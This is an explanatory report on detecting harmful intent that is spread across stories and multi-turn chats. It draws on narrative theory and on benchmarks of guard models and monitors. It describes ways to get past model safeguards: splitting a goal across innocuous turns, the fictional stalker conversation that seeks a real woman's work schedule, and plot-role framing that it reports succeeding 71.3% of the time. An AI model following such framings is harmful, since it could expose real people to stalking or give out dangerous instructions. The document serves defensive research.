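# Detecting harmful intent spread across the structure of a story

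## What it means for a story to carry harmful intent

People use chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write fiction, and a great deal of fiction is about crime, cruelty and obsession. The companies that run the assistants also try to keep them from helping anyone hurt somebody. Helping with such fiction usually doesn't conflict with that goal, because people who want something harmful mostly ask for it outright. The hard case is *distributed intent*, a harmful purpose that a reader can infer from how the parts of a story, or of a long conversation about a story, fit together, but not from any single part.

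Harmful intent spread across a story is hard to detect mostly because innocent stories also spread their meaning across many sentences. A good detective novel doesn't reveal the answer in every sentence, and fiction writers routinely use misdirection and unreliable narrators.

### Topic, content and purpose

A text's topic, content and purpose are easy to confuse. The topic is what the text is about, the content is what it contains, including anything a reader could use or be hurt by, and the purpose is what the person asking for it wants to achieve. Any one of these can be harmful while the other two are fine.

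A grim topic is the weakest sign of harmful intent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes a plain factual account as a sample answer to a user who asks about ISIS. A history student needs that information, and providing it harms no one. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internal activations, distinguishes topic from intent and from context of use. Two requests can share a topic and most of their wording even when only one of the askers has permission to do what they are asking about.

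A response to an innocent request can contain harmful content. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to summarize a public forum thread. If the people in the thread are coordinating abuse of a real person, the summary may contain harassing material that the user never sought.

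A harmless topic and harmless content can also serve a harmful purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, gives the example of someone asking how to whittle a knife. Claude should explain, but it should decline if the person says he wants the knife to kill his sister, even though the instructions would be the same.

That person stated his purpose. Most people don't, and the same words often fit several purposes. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive safety guardrails, uses this ambiguity by pairing each query in its test material with a benign scenario and a malicious one. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious from the wording alone, and concede that this is partly subjective. Their example is a request to exploit a particular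 software flaw, which is routine work for a security tester.

Models also have trouble separating these things. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) labeled the same texts separately for offensive surface wording, the author's harmful intent and usable guidance. Surface wording isn't quite the same as topic, but it misleads in much the same way. A user's question about how to kill a person and get away with it has harmful intent but contains no guidance, yet Llama-3.1-70B, one of the four models tested, marked it as harmful on both counts. Among texts from real chatbot conversations whose intent and guidance labels differ, the four models got both labels right on between 6% and 17%. The reference labels came from another model's scores. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators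 matched those labels 84% of the time for intent and 98% for guidance. The confusion is easy to fall into, but all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, recommend giving every conversation two separate yes-or-no labels, one for intent and one for content. Intent without content means that somebody tried and the model refused. Content without intent is the case of the forum thread. Both together mean that a safeguard failed, if the system itself produced the material. Neither label applies to other conversations, including safe talk about a nasty topic. A single label can't serve both a company that might care only about blocking the content in its consumer chatbot and a business that might want to log every bad intent, refused or not, so that its security team can look into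 repeat offenders.

### Propaganda and containers

Some stories do harm through what they mean as a whole. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two pictures from a 1936 Nazi children's book. In the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Neither picture alone shows anything very unusual, but a child who sees them side by side comes away believing that the lawyer got rich by ruining his clients.

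In other stories, the plot is only a way to deliver instructions for a crime. One character explains to another how to commit it, in enough detail that a reader could do it too.

A rough way to tell propaganda from a story used as a container is to remove the names, the setting and the plot. If the story was a container, the information is still there and still works. Without its plot, the 1936 book is just some drawings of people in a lawyer's office. Propaganda does its damage when other people read it, whereas the contents of a container are already dangerous in the hands of the person who asked for them.

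Anthropic lists "fictional propaganda" and "specific information about how to commit crimes" together as things that creative writing can require, and wants Claude to weigh the value of the work against the chance that somebody is using it as a shield. OpenAI has separate rules for them, one against content that praises or aids violent extremist agendas and one against detailed steps for illicit or dangerous activities. The distinction matters because a safeguard designed for one harm may miss the other. The policy in *PL-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system based on probabilistic logic, permits fictional discussion of harmful topics so long as the reply gives no actionable guidance for wrongdoing. That is a sensible rule for stories used to hide instructions, but a propaganda story that gives no such guidance would be allowed if that clause were the only test.

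### One long request, or many turns

A user may supply the whole story at once, in which case whoever checks it has the full text and the difficulty is interpreting it. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play, educational framing and long narratives among the places where people hide malicious requests, and notes that harmless prompts often contain alarming words.

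When a story develops over many turns, anyone judging its intent must decide before the ending exists. At turn t, they have only the *trajectory*, the turns from x₁ to xₜ. The user can adapt later turns to the assistant's earlier answers. A detector that receives only the latest message has even less information.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a more precise version of the problem, which they call a decomposition attack. A user splits a harmful goal h into requests q₁ to qₖ that together accomplish h, though no single request does. Distributed intent is a looser notion because it concerns what a reader can infer rather than what the requests accomplish. For example, the pictures in the 1936 book don't accomplish a task in the paper's sense, and a stalker may reveal his intent well before he has everything he needs.

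### A man looking for someone

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short story about Daniel, a man who wants to find the woman who left him. In the second turn, the user asks for more about Daniel's feelings, including whether he is angry and what he imagines saying to her. In the third, Daniel begins to search, and the user asks how the search affects him. In the fourth, the user gives the woman a full name, a job as a physiotherapist and a real home town. In the fifth, the user asks for the clinic in the story to be a real one too. In the sixth, the user asks whether a physiotherapist of that name works there, and on which days, so that the ending will be accurate.

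None of these turns is remarkable on its own. Many novels contain material like that in turns one to three, and writers often put real towns and buildings in their books. Without the other five, the sixth turn is a question a patient would ask before booking an appointment. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should decline to give out anyone's personal phone number but may list a town's estate agents with their business contact details. The contact details of a physiotherapist's clinic seem at first to be allowed too.

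Together, the six turns suggest a man trying to find his former partner by asking a chatbot where she will be on a given day. The first turn supplies a motive, the fourth a target and the sixth a place and time. A check on the sixth turn alone would miss the motive. The turns work as setup and payoff, where a later story element fixes the significance of an earlier one, but here the payoff would happen outside the story. The author decides what Daniel feels, but the last question has a true answer that concerns a living woman.

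On the other reading, which is just as coherent, the user is a novelist. Novels about stalkers are common, some of the people who write them have been stalked themselves, and exact details make the books better. She made up the name, and at the sixth turn it occurs to her that a real physiotherapist might have it. Checking is responsible, because she can rename the character if there is a match. She asks about days because her last scene takes place on a Saturday and she would like the clinic to be open. The conversation drifts from feelings to facts because writers often begin with the character and check the details last.

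The six turns don't establish which of these is the case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says more generally that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent, or how they will later use an answer.

Whether the story counts as harassment depends largely on whether the woman is real. Berlin and Swanda's rules for harassment exclude fiction without a real target, but models differ in how well they apply the exclusion. In 93% of the cases where the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with the much stronger Opus 4.6, Nano was flagging too much, and it tended to mistake the names of fictional characters for real targets. Stronger models disagreed far less often, but three of them still had 191 disagreements, of which more than 30 concerned role-play personas directed at real people. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found most of it ambiguous,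 because a human could reach a verdict only by already having a view of how suspicious to be of the user.

For cases like this, Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. In the case of the six turns, most of the thousand are probably writers, so accusing the sender of stalking would be wrong nearly every time. But whether to look up the clinic's real timetable is a separate decision. An invented timetable would serve a writer almost as well, while looking up the real one could do one woman great harm. Anthropic says some tasks are risky enough to decline even if only one sender in a thousand could use them to harm others.

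### Refusals, guard models and monitors

Several safeguards could act on Daniel's story. The chat model's own safety training leads it to refuse some requests or answer them only in part, but it has to make that judgment while also trying to write a good reply. A *guard model* is a separate model that only checks requests or replies for harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's guard model, which labels both the user's input and the model's output as safe, unsafe or controversial. Its categories include unauthorized disclosure of personal information, so it might catch the answer to the sixth turn even if it labeled the question safe. A *conversation monitor* keeps a running record across turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes one that tracks how far the conversation has drifted in meaning, what it has disclosed so far and whether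 the model's refusals are softening. Pramod and colleagues call safety training brittle, which is a good reason to add the other safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI listed refusals, classifiers and offline detection as defenses against cyber abuse for its Astra model, and reported work on handling context across separate conversations. Anthropic likewise reminds Claude that it is not the last line of defense.

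### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers test a detector on cases that people have already labeled harmful or harmless. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the detector catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. The table shows made-up counts for one detector in two settings.

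| | Test set, half harmful | Everyday use, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless, flagged | 5 | 495 |
| Harmless, passed | 95 | 9,405 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The detector has the same recall and false-positive rate in both columns, but its precision is much lower in the right-hand one because harmless conversations there outnumber harmful ones by ninety-nine to one. Of the 585 conversations it flags, 495 are harmless, and some of those will belong to novelists. Pramod and colleagues don't report F1 for this reason, since misuse is rare in the real world but common in any benchmark built to study it. Instead, they report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%. Even that limit is generous, since it would allow almost 990 false alarms among the 9,900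 harmless conversations in the right-hand column.

*Attack success rate* is the share of test attacks in which the attacker obtains the harmful reply. It depends on the whole defense, not only the detector. Suppose the detector flags 90 of 100 attacks, the system blocks those 90, and the chat model refuses 6 of the 10 that get through. The attack success rate is then 4%, while the detector's recall is 90%. Both measures also depend on which conversations a data set labels harmful. According to *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), some data sets include every conversation in which the user tried to get a harmful reply, and others include only those in which the assistant gave one. Under the second rule, a conversation in which the assistant turned away a real stalker at the sixth turn is labeled harmless, so flagging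 it counts as a false positive.

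## How misdirection, viewpoint and setup hide a purpose

Literary critics have studied for about a century how a text can convey something that none of its sentences states. Most of their answers start by separating what happens in a story from how it is told. The Russian Formalists, a school of early twentieth-century critics, called the events in chronological order the *fabula*, and the order and manner in which readers learn of them the *syuzhet*. In a murder mystery, for example, the syuzhet usually starts with the discovery of the body, although the fabula starts earlier, with the killer's motive.

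### The story, the telling and the teller

The French theorist Genette (1980), in *Narrative Discourse*, counted the act of telling as a third element. His example is Ulysses, who in the *Odyssey* tells his hosts, the Phaeacians, about his adventures since the fall of Troy. The adventures are the story, the speech is the narrative, and his act of speaking is the narrating. Genette adds that the narrating matters much more if Ulysses is lying, because the adventures then exist only in the telling.

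A chatbot is in roughly the same position as the Phaeacians listening to Odysseus, because it must work out from the speech alone what is true and why the speaker is saying it. Genette points out that readers can check a work of history against other documents, but the events of a novel exist only in the novel. A request for fiction mixes the two situations. Daniel, who is searching for the woman who left him, is invented, but the woman, a physiotherapist, may be real, and the user certainly is.

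The user's purpose belongs to the act of telling the story, which computer scientists have studied least. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys 68 papers and sorts them by what they examine: the story's events (the fabula), the way the text presents them, the narration, or the occasion on which somebody tells the story. Most papers deal with the events and their presentation. Fewer deal with the occasion, and hardly any with the narration. The survey isn't about safety, but research that rarely examines who is telling a story offers little help in building safeguards to detect why a user is asking for one.

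### Misdirection

Detective writers hide things in plain view. Emmott and Alexander (2014), in *Foregrounding, burying and plot construction*, describe two parts of the technique. Foregrounding draws attention to something, and burying puts something where readers are unlikely to notice it. Readers normally expect prominent things to be important, and detective writers exploit that expectation.

In Agatha Christie's "Murder in the Mews," Hercule Poirot and Inspector Japp examine a dead woman's desk, which holds an inkstand, a blotter, a pen tray, a calendar and a showy green quill pen. Poirot takes out the quill to look at it, and his last glance on leaving the room is at the quill, but it has no bearing on the case. The important clues are that the pen tray stands to the left of the blotter, because the woman was left-handed, and that somebody has removed the used sheet of blotting paper.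 She shot herself, and somebody has made it look like murder.

Misdirection works because human attention is limited. Psychologists have found that people notice less of the information in a subordinate clause, and that they often notice one aspect of a scene and miss the rest. Emmott and Alexander list other ways to hide a clue, such as describing it vaguely or mentioning it before the reader has a puzzle to solve.

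Much of this misdirection doesn't affect a classifier that scores one sentence at a time, because it scores the pen tray separately from the quill. But the classifier fails completely against another method on Emmott and Alexander's list, splitting up the information that an inference needs. The pen tray and the wound appear in different sentences, and neither sentence connects them. The missing sheet is even harder to detect, because the only sign of it is that the remaining sheets are clean. A safeguard that reads the whole text can combine the clues, but it still has to decide which details matter, and the most prominent ones may mislead it as they mislead people.

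Misdirection can show up as a mismatch between what the story emphasizes and what the user focuses on. In Daniel's story the clinic is background, yet the last two turns are entirely about it. Christie had to mention her clues because her readers expected a fair puzzle. Someone who misuses a story has no such obligation, but he needs a usable answer, so he has to bring up what he is after sooner or later. However, a novelist checking her facts also focuses on background details, and mystery writers routinely hide clues. Emmott and Alexander base their account on literary texts and experiments with human readers, so it applies to safeguards only by analogy.

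### Viewpoint and stories within stories

Genette complained that critics had confused two questions, who sees the events and who speaks. He called the first *focalization*, or viewpoint in everyday language. According to *Focalization*, an entry in the living handbook of narratology, a narrator may tell more than any character knows, only what one character knows, or less than the character knows. Henry James's *What Maisie Knew* mostly keeps to what a child knows. Maisie sees and hears things that she doesn't understand but that readers can easily work out. Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" goes further and reports a couple's conversation without interpreting it.

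A sentence-level check on either text would find very little, because the writer leaves the reader to infer the important part. This is an ordinary literary technique and no reason for suspicion. Breaches of viewpoint are more informative, and Genette named two kinds. *Paralipsis* is leaving out something that the viewpoint character must know. The narrator of Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is the murderer, and he leaves the murder out of his account. According to an article on CrimeReads, Christie tells the truth through him while hiding the whole truth. *Paralepsis* is the reverse: including information that the viewpoint should exclude. James at one point gives the thoughts of Maisie's mother, which Maisie couldn't know.

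Paralepsis, in which a narrator gives more information than the viewpoint allows, is more useful to a detector than paralipsis, in which the narrator withholds information, because an excess is easier to see than an omission. If a frightened teenager narrates a story and sounds like a technical manual for one paragraph, someone other than the narrator wanted that paragraph there. But Genette held that each text sets its own norm, so a detector would have to learn what this narrator usually knows before it could identify an excess. James broke his own norm with nothing to hide, and inexperienced writers often do the same.

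The timing of a change in viewpoint can also be a sign of a hidden purpose. Suppose Daniel's story has stayed inside his head for five turns. At the sixth, the user moves the story to the clinic's front desk and has Daniel ask the receptionist which days the woman works, rather than asking directly. A safeguard that checks who wants the information will then identify a fictional character, although only someone outside the story needs the answer to be true. The warning sign is therefore a user who gives a question to a character but keeps insisting on an accurate reply. Even then, the user may be a novelist who cares about accuracy. This reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, but testing it would require an experiment that compares such shifts in honest and dishonest requests.

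Stories within stories put more narrators between the user and the question. *Narratology*, a summary of concepts from the critic Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan, calls a story told by a fictional character, such as Ulysses's speech in Homer, *hypodiegetic*. Readers don't take everything Ulysses says as Homer's own claim, because Ulysses may be boasting, and they attribute less to the author with each added narrator. To a safeguard that checks one sentence at a time, a sentence from an inner story may look exactly like one from the outer story or a plain statement by the user.

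Much great literature nests one story inside another, so nesting alone doesn't show harmful intent. A better sign is an outer story that could be deleted without changing the inner one. Such an outer story is probably there as a disguise, though it may also be bad writing. In the *Odyssey*, by contrast, Ulysses's tale explains how he came to be alone among strangers, and the poem would be incomplete without it.

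### Unreliable narrators and lying users

The critic Wayne Booth introduced the unreliable narrator in 1961. *Unreliability*, another entry in the handbook, quotes his definition, which calls narrators reliable if their words and actions fit "the norms of the work" and unreliable if they don't. These norms are those of the *implied author*, the author as a reader would picture him from the work alone. In Ambrose Bierce's "Oil of Dog," the narrator recalls helping his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, which he thinks nature put there for the purpose. Bierce plainly doesn't share the narrator's view. Booth described a secret communion between the implied author and the reader that excludes the narrator.

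James Phelan later refined the idea by separating three things narrators do: they report, interpret and evaluate, and they can do each wrongly or insufficiently. Bierce's narrator reports events fairly but judges them appallingly, while Christie's murderer reports too little. To spot these failures, critics look for facts that contradict the narrator, other characters who see things differently, and places where the narrator contradicts himself.

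The same tests are a poor fit for a user who says that he is writing a novel, because a user isn't a narrator. The living handbook of narratology's *Narrator* treats the narrator as a strictly textual category, distinct from the author. An author who creates an unreliable narrator usually wants readers to notice the unreliability and leaves signs so that they can. A lying user hopes that nobody will notice, so any contradictions in his story are accidental, and a careful liar will leave few. Honest users also contradict themselves often, because they forget what they wrote earlier or change the plot.

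The narrator's honesty is also independent of the user's. A detector that counted an unreliable narrator against the user would flag an honest novelist who has Daniel narrate and call his stalking love. It would also miss a real stalker who writes Daniel as candid about what he is doing.

The critic Tamar Yacobi described five ways in which readers make sense of an oddity in a text. They may blame the author's carelessness, attribute it to the genre, accept it as how the fictional world works, decide that the work needs it for some effect, or conclude that the narrator is unreliable. A safeguard has to consider a sixth explanation, that the user is lying about why he wants the text. The other five are innocent, and they explain most oddities in most stories. Researchers have tested whether models can recognize unreliable narrators, but this measures how well a model reads fiction, which is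 a different skill from telling when a user is lying.

### Setup and payoff

In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry Baskerville's boots disappears from his London hotel. It seems a silly thing to steal until readers learn, much later, that the villain needed it to set a hound on Sir Henry's scent. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the boot to show that a trigger comes between a setup and its payoff. The trigger is whatever has to happen before the payoff makes sense, which here is the discovery that there is a hound and that its owner needs a scent for it to follow.

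Yun and colleagues collected setups and payoffs from summaries of books. A language model proposed pairs of sentences, and after a further check two other models had to agree that each pair qualified. One condition was that a reader could reasonably take the setup for deliberate foreshadowing only after seeing the payoff. No detector, however capable, can recognize a setup that truly meets this condition if it must give a final verdict before seeing the payoff. For example, the sentence about the boot is harmless when it appears, and a sentence-level check won't go back to it when the hound turns up.

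A detector can instead leave its verdict open. Yun and colleagues' story-writing system keeps a list of unresolved setups, each with its trigger and expected payoff. Before each new scene, the system checks which triggers have occurred. Afterwards, it removes resolved setups and adds new ones. They built it to improve fiction, because models often leave setups unresolved, and their experiments don't concern safety. Still, a conversation monitor could keep a similar list. For Daniel's story, the list would hold a grievance, a full name and a real town, and the monitor would recheck them all when the user asked about the clinic.

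This would take a lot of work in long conversations. With n details on the list, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might belong together. Two hundred details, which isn't many for a novel in progress, make 19,900 pairs. Almost all of them mean nothing, and some will look sinister by chance.

The best sign of a hidden purpose is a detail that the story sets up but that has a use outside it, like the real clinic's timetable. A detail that is set up but has no use in the story or outside it is much weaker evidence, because drafts are unfinished and people abandon conversations halfway.

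### Telling out of order

Ulysses describes his adventures to the Phaeacians eight books into the *Odyssey*, when they are already over. Proust delays explanations longer. His hero, as a boy at a seaside resort, notices a stranger staring at him, and understands only much later who the man was and what the stare meant. Proust told a correspondent that he had to portray his hero's mistakes without saying they were mistakes, and accept that some readers would take them for Proust's own opinions.

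The order in which a story reveals information doesn't affect a safeguard that checks each sentence separately, but it can mislead a more sophisticated one. A monitor that looks for steady drift toward danger relies on the conversation becoming more worrying as it goes on. Daniel's six turns do become more worrying, as they move from feelings to facts. The same six pieces of information would add up to the same thing in any order, but in some orders the conversation would seem to become less worrying.

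A detector could deal with disordered telling by rebuilding the fabula. It would list who wants what, who knows what and what has happened, put the list in chronological order, and judge that instead of the transcript. This adds a step that can go wrong, because if a model misreads the plot, the detector will judge a false chronology. None of the work described here shows that disordered telling defeats a monitor, so the concern is an inference from how such monitors work.

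Besides order, Genette studied *duration*, the relation between how long events last and how much text they get. Novelists spend pages on a moment and then skip several years in a line. If a story moves quickly everywhere except in one technical passage, which it narrates minute by minute, that passage may contain more detail than the plot needs. Usually the plot needs only the outcome, such as whether the lock opened. But thriller readers enjoy procedure, and a thriller writer may slow down there simply to please them. Pace can help find passages that deserve a closer look, but it doesn't show why they were written.

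### Plot roles

Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist, noticed that the folktales he studied had different characters but almost the same structure. He identified 31 *functions*, actions defined by what they contribute to the plot, such as the hero leaving home or the defeat of the villain. A dragon that carries off a princess and a neighbor who steals a horse both perform the function Propp called villainy. The functions come in a fixed order, though a tale may skip some. Liu and colleagues describe a program from around 1960, by the linguist Joseph Grimes, that produced fairy tales by choosing some of Propp's functions at random, putting them in order and filling in simple prose.

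Readers who know a story pattern accept almost anything that fills an expected role in it. Once a hero sets out to defeat a villain, they assume he will find a way to do it and rarely ask whether it would work. A safeguard that checks each sentence separately misses the pattern, but a model that recognizes the pattern may make a worse mistake by treating dangerous content as just a part the story needs.

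In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) found that models that refuse a direct request often comply when asked to analyze a plot role containing the same content. The attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average across 26 models. Of the devices discussed here, plot roles have the most direct evidence that they can get past models' safety training. Researchers have also tried nesting fiction inside fiction, in earlier work cited in the paper. Tests of setup and payoff measure storytelling ability, and the case for the remaining devices rests mostly on literary theory.

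If dangerous content is in a story only to serve the plot, it should be replaceable. A detector, or the chat model itself, could keep the plot and replace the dangerous part with something vague or invented. A user who wanted the story may well be satisfied with this version. Users who wanted the dangerous content will ask for it back, but so will some novelists who find the vague version flat, so a single objection is poor evidence of harmful intent.

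Even the models that resisted rarely identified what was harmful in the text. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that these models were being cautious and hadn't recognized the hidden content. If so, the same caution could make them refuse innocent stories. Bisconti and colleagues take two explanations for the failures from earlier work on attacks, and think both probably apply at once. Models may have learned to refuse mostly from plainly worded requests, so that this training doesn't carry over to stories. The legitimate task of interpretation may also conflict with the rule against giving harmful help and override it.

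Bisconti and colleagues propose comparing models' *attention patterns* for narrative requests with those for plain requests that have the same harmful intent. These patterns are the weights a language model gives to earlier parts of the text as it produces each new word. The researchers concede that attention patterns can be misleading explanations of what a model does, and that a single component may respond to several unrelated features. But others have used attention patterns to detect when a model is making things up, so the patterns may be useful in practice even if they explain little. Bisconti and colleagues also speculate that different models converge on similar internal structure. That would explain why so many are vulnerable to narrative requests, and it might allow a defense developed on one model to work on others.

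Their comparison keeps the intent fixed and changes the form, which is the right way to learn how a story affects a model. To build a detector, researchers would also need harmless stories with the same plot roles, so that they could keep the form fixed and change only the intent. Models may well process any story differently from a plain request, and a detector trained on that difference would flag harmless fiction too.

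## How well models follow plots, viewpoints and characters' aims

A detector that rebuilds a story's chronology or lists its loose ends is limited by how well its language model understands the story. The model has to recognize an untrustworthy narrator, keep track of plot facts, connect early details with later ones, and work out what each character knows and wants. Researchers have tested all of these skills, though rarely with safety in mind. Many of the published scores are low, but most come from models of 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The scores are now useful mainly for showing which skills were hard for models and what mistakes they made.

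### Unreliable narrators

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) gathered 817 first-person texts into a data set called TUNa for *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*. About 500 are passages of fiction, and the rest are blog posts, hotel reviews, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Ten people with degrees in English literature labeled the texts. At least two of them read each text, and their independent judgments mostly agreed.

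The labels cover three kinds of unreliability. Some narrators show it through verbal tics, such as hedging, digressing or admitting that they have forgotten things. Some clash with another point of view, usually because another character contradicts them. Others resemble a stock unreliable character: the naïf, the madman, the rogue or the clown. Six language models assigned the labels without being given any examples. The table gives the range of their F1 scores, out of 100 and averaged over the possible labels, next to the score that random guessing would get if every label were equally common.

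| Kind of unreliability | Possible labels | Models' F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics | 2 | 42–60 | 50 |
| Clash with another view | 3 | 19–32 | 33 |
| Character type | 5 | 17–29 | 20 |

The models did best on verbal tics and far worse on character type. Much of the drop comes from the number of labels, because it is harder to guess correctly among five options than two. Brei and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble as the judgment gets more abstract, which may also be true. Compared with guessing, the models were poor at all three tasks. Examples and extra training helped somewhat, but no method got a model above 31 on character type.

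For safety purposes, the bigger limitation is that TUNa leaves out narrators who deceive on purpose. Brei and colleagues follow Booth, who held that an unreliable narrator is mistaken rather than consciously lying. They took their hotel reviews from a collection of real and fake ones, and used only the real ones. A model with a perfect score on TUNa would be good at spotting confused, biased and forgetful narrators, but it might still accept any user's claim to be writing a novel. It might also class honest people as unreliable, since a careful witness who often says "I think" and "maybe" counts as unreliable under the first heading.

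### Contradictions in the plot

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. They made the contradictions by editing old stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. For example, if the first act mentions a soldier's wooden leg, a language model picks out that fact and rewrites the whole story as if the soldier had two good legs. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so the soldier has a wooden leg at the beginning and two good legs later. At least three people checked each result and discarded any without a real contradiction. The finished test, FlawedFictions, has 207 flawed stories and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words.

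Random guessing would score 50%, and several models did little better. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50%, and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 63% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 76%, matching nine English majors who judged a sample of 50 stories. On a second set of fairy tales, which averaged about 2,700 words, the top score was 61%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56%. A novelist's conversation with a chatbot can easily be ten times as long as those tales.

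Sclar and colleagues also tried a simple program that checked pairs of sentences for contradictions. It scored 53% and almost never found the right pair, because two sentences that seem to contradict each other in isolation often make sense in the story. A monitor that checked a conversation's details in pairs could misjudge them for the same reason.

When a character was bluffing or pretending to be nice, the models often took this for an error in the plot, and they sometimes objected to magic in fairy tales. The human readers rarely did either, and their mistakes came mostly from overlooking details. A model that treats a character's lie as the author's error has missed what the character is trying to do, which is a serious weakness in a safeguard that has to reason about aims.

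Training can raise these low scores. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding correct answers on some of the FlawedFictions stories. Its accuracy on the remaining stories rose from 57% to 89%, well above the English majors' accuracy. But a language model edited every flawed story, while the sound ones are unedited human writing, so the trained model may have learned to recognize the editing rather than find plot holes. One version got 85% right while producing about eight tokens (words or pieces of words) per story, compared with 400 before training. Eight tokens seems very few for checking a whole plot, although a model also does computation while reading that doesn't appear in its output. A fair test would need sound stories that a model had edited just as heavily.

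### Setups and payoffs

The plot holes in FlawedFictions all conflict with something the story has already established, whereas a setup involves no conflict and its purpose only becomes clear later. Yun and colleagues found 629 triples of setup, trigger and payoff in summaries of 148 books. The payoff typically comes 13 sentences after the setup, but in one case it comes 230 sentences after.

In the recognition test, models read each summary one sentence at a time. The prompt specified a setup, and after each sentence the model had to decide whether the payoff had arrived. An answer within three sentences of the right place counted as correct. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models tested, was correct in 58% of cases. It answered too early 235 times, often because it mistook a character's intention or preparations for the event itself, and too late only 17 times. An explicit trigger condition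 raised its score to 70% and cut the early answers to 166.

If a conversation monitor answered early too, it would raise false alarms. It might flag Daniel's story as soon as the user gives the woman a real home town, several turns before anyone asks where she will be. The test was also easier than monitoring, because a monitor would have to work out which of the two hundred details in a long conversation is the setup.

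Writing a payoff turned out to be a separate skill from recognizing one. Yun and colleagues stopped stories just before the payoff and asked models to continue. Continuations scored 1 if they implied the real payoff, 0.5 if they were neutral and 0 if they contradicted it. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.57, so it mostly wrote plausible sentences that ignored the setup. With the triples, its average rose to 0.91, but the system puts the expected payoff into the prompt, and a model that can write an ending it has been given may be unable to work one out. The recognition scores matter more for detection, because a monitor doesn't need to write the ending.

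### What characters know and want

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want *theory of mind*. In the classic test for children, Sally puts a toy on a bed and leaves the room, then Anne hides it under the bed. Children without a developed theory of mind expect Sally to look under the bed, because that is where the toy is. Getachew and Saparov (2025) argue in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* that a model without theory of mind might not understand the perspective of a user who means harm.

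Two tests give conflicting results on whether characters' aims are especially hard for models to follow. In *EvolvTrip*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built LitCharToM, a set of 2,539 multiple-choice questions about the beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions of characters in 20 classic novels. The best models got about 71% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Questions about intentions were slightly easier than questions about beliefs. *EvolvTrip* states that all the models did worse when they also had to read summaries of earlier chapters, but its results show that the smaller models lost several points while the strongest ones held steady or gained a little.

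Getachew and Saparov found the opposite pattern with StorySim, a program that generates stories by randomly filling in events around a few that a researcher chooses. The stories therefore can't have been in the models' training data. In a typical story, characters go in and out of rooms for 100 events, and the model has to say where one character thinks another is. Students who had never seen the task averaged 96%. Every model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, scored lowest on questions about goal-directed behavior. Progress was also slow on harder questions about belief. GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4 by only nine points on questions about where one character thinks that a second character thinks a third is.

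The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that novelists tell readers a good deal about what characters intend, while StorySim's characters mostly just move around. Models may also have learned from discussions of famous novels in their training data. A harmful user is more like a character in StorySim, since he doesn't state his aim and nobody has published discussions of him.

A model can answer questions about a story correctly and still misunderstand what its characters know. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list what every character in a short story believes, including about each other's beliefs. Across 895 stories, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 of 62 out of 100. Models extracted plain facts more reliably than the beliefs of particular characters. When models were given the beliefs and asked to label them, one of their weakest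 areas was judging whether a belief was private, shared or public. In some cases, a model answered every ordinary question about a story correctly, but its list of beliefs wrongly showed a character knowing about an event that had happened while he was away.

The exact scores are uncertain because one language model wrote the reference lists and another judged the matches. Changing the judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking stayed much the same. The weakness still matters for detecting harmful intent in stories. In Daniel's story, a safeguard that fails to track who knows what can't distinguish a request that fills a gap in Daniel's knowledge from one that fills a gap in the user's.

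### Whether the hard part is bookkeeping

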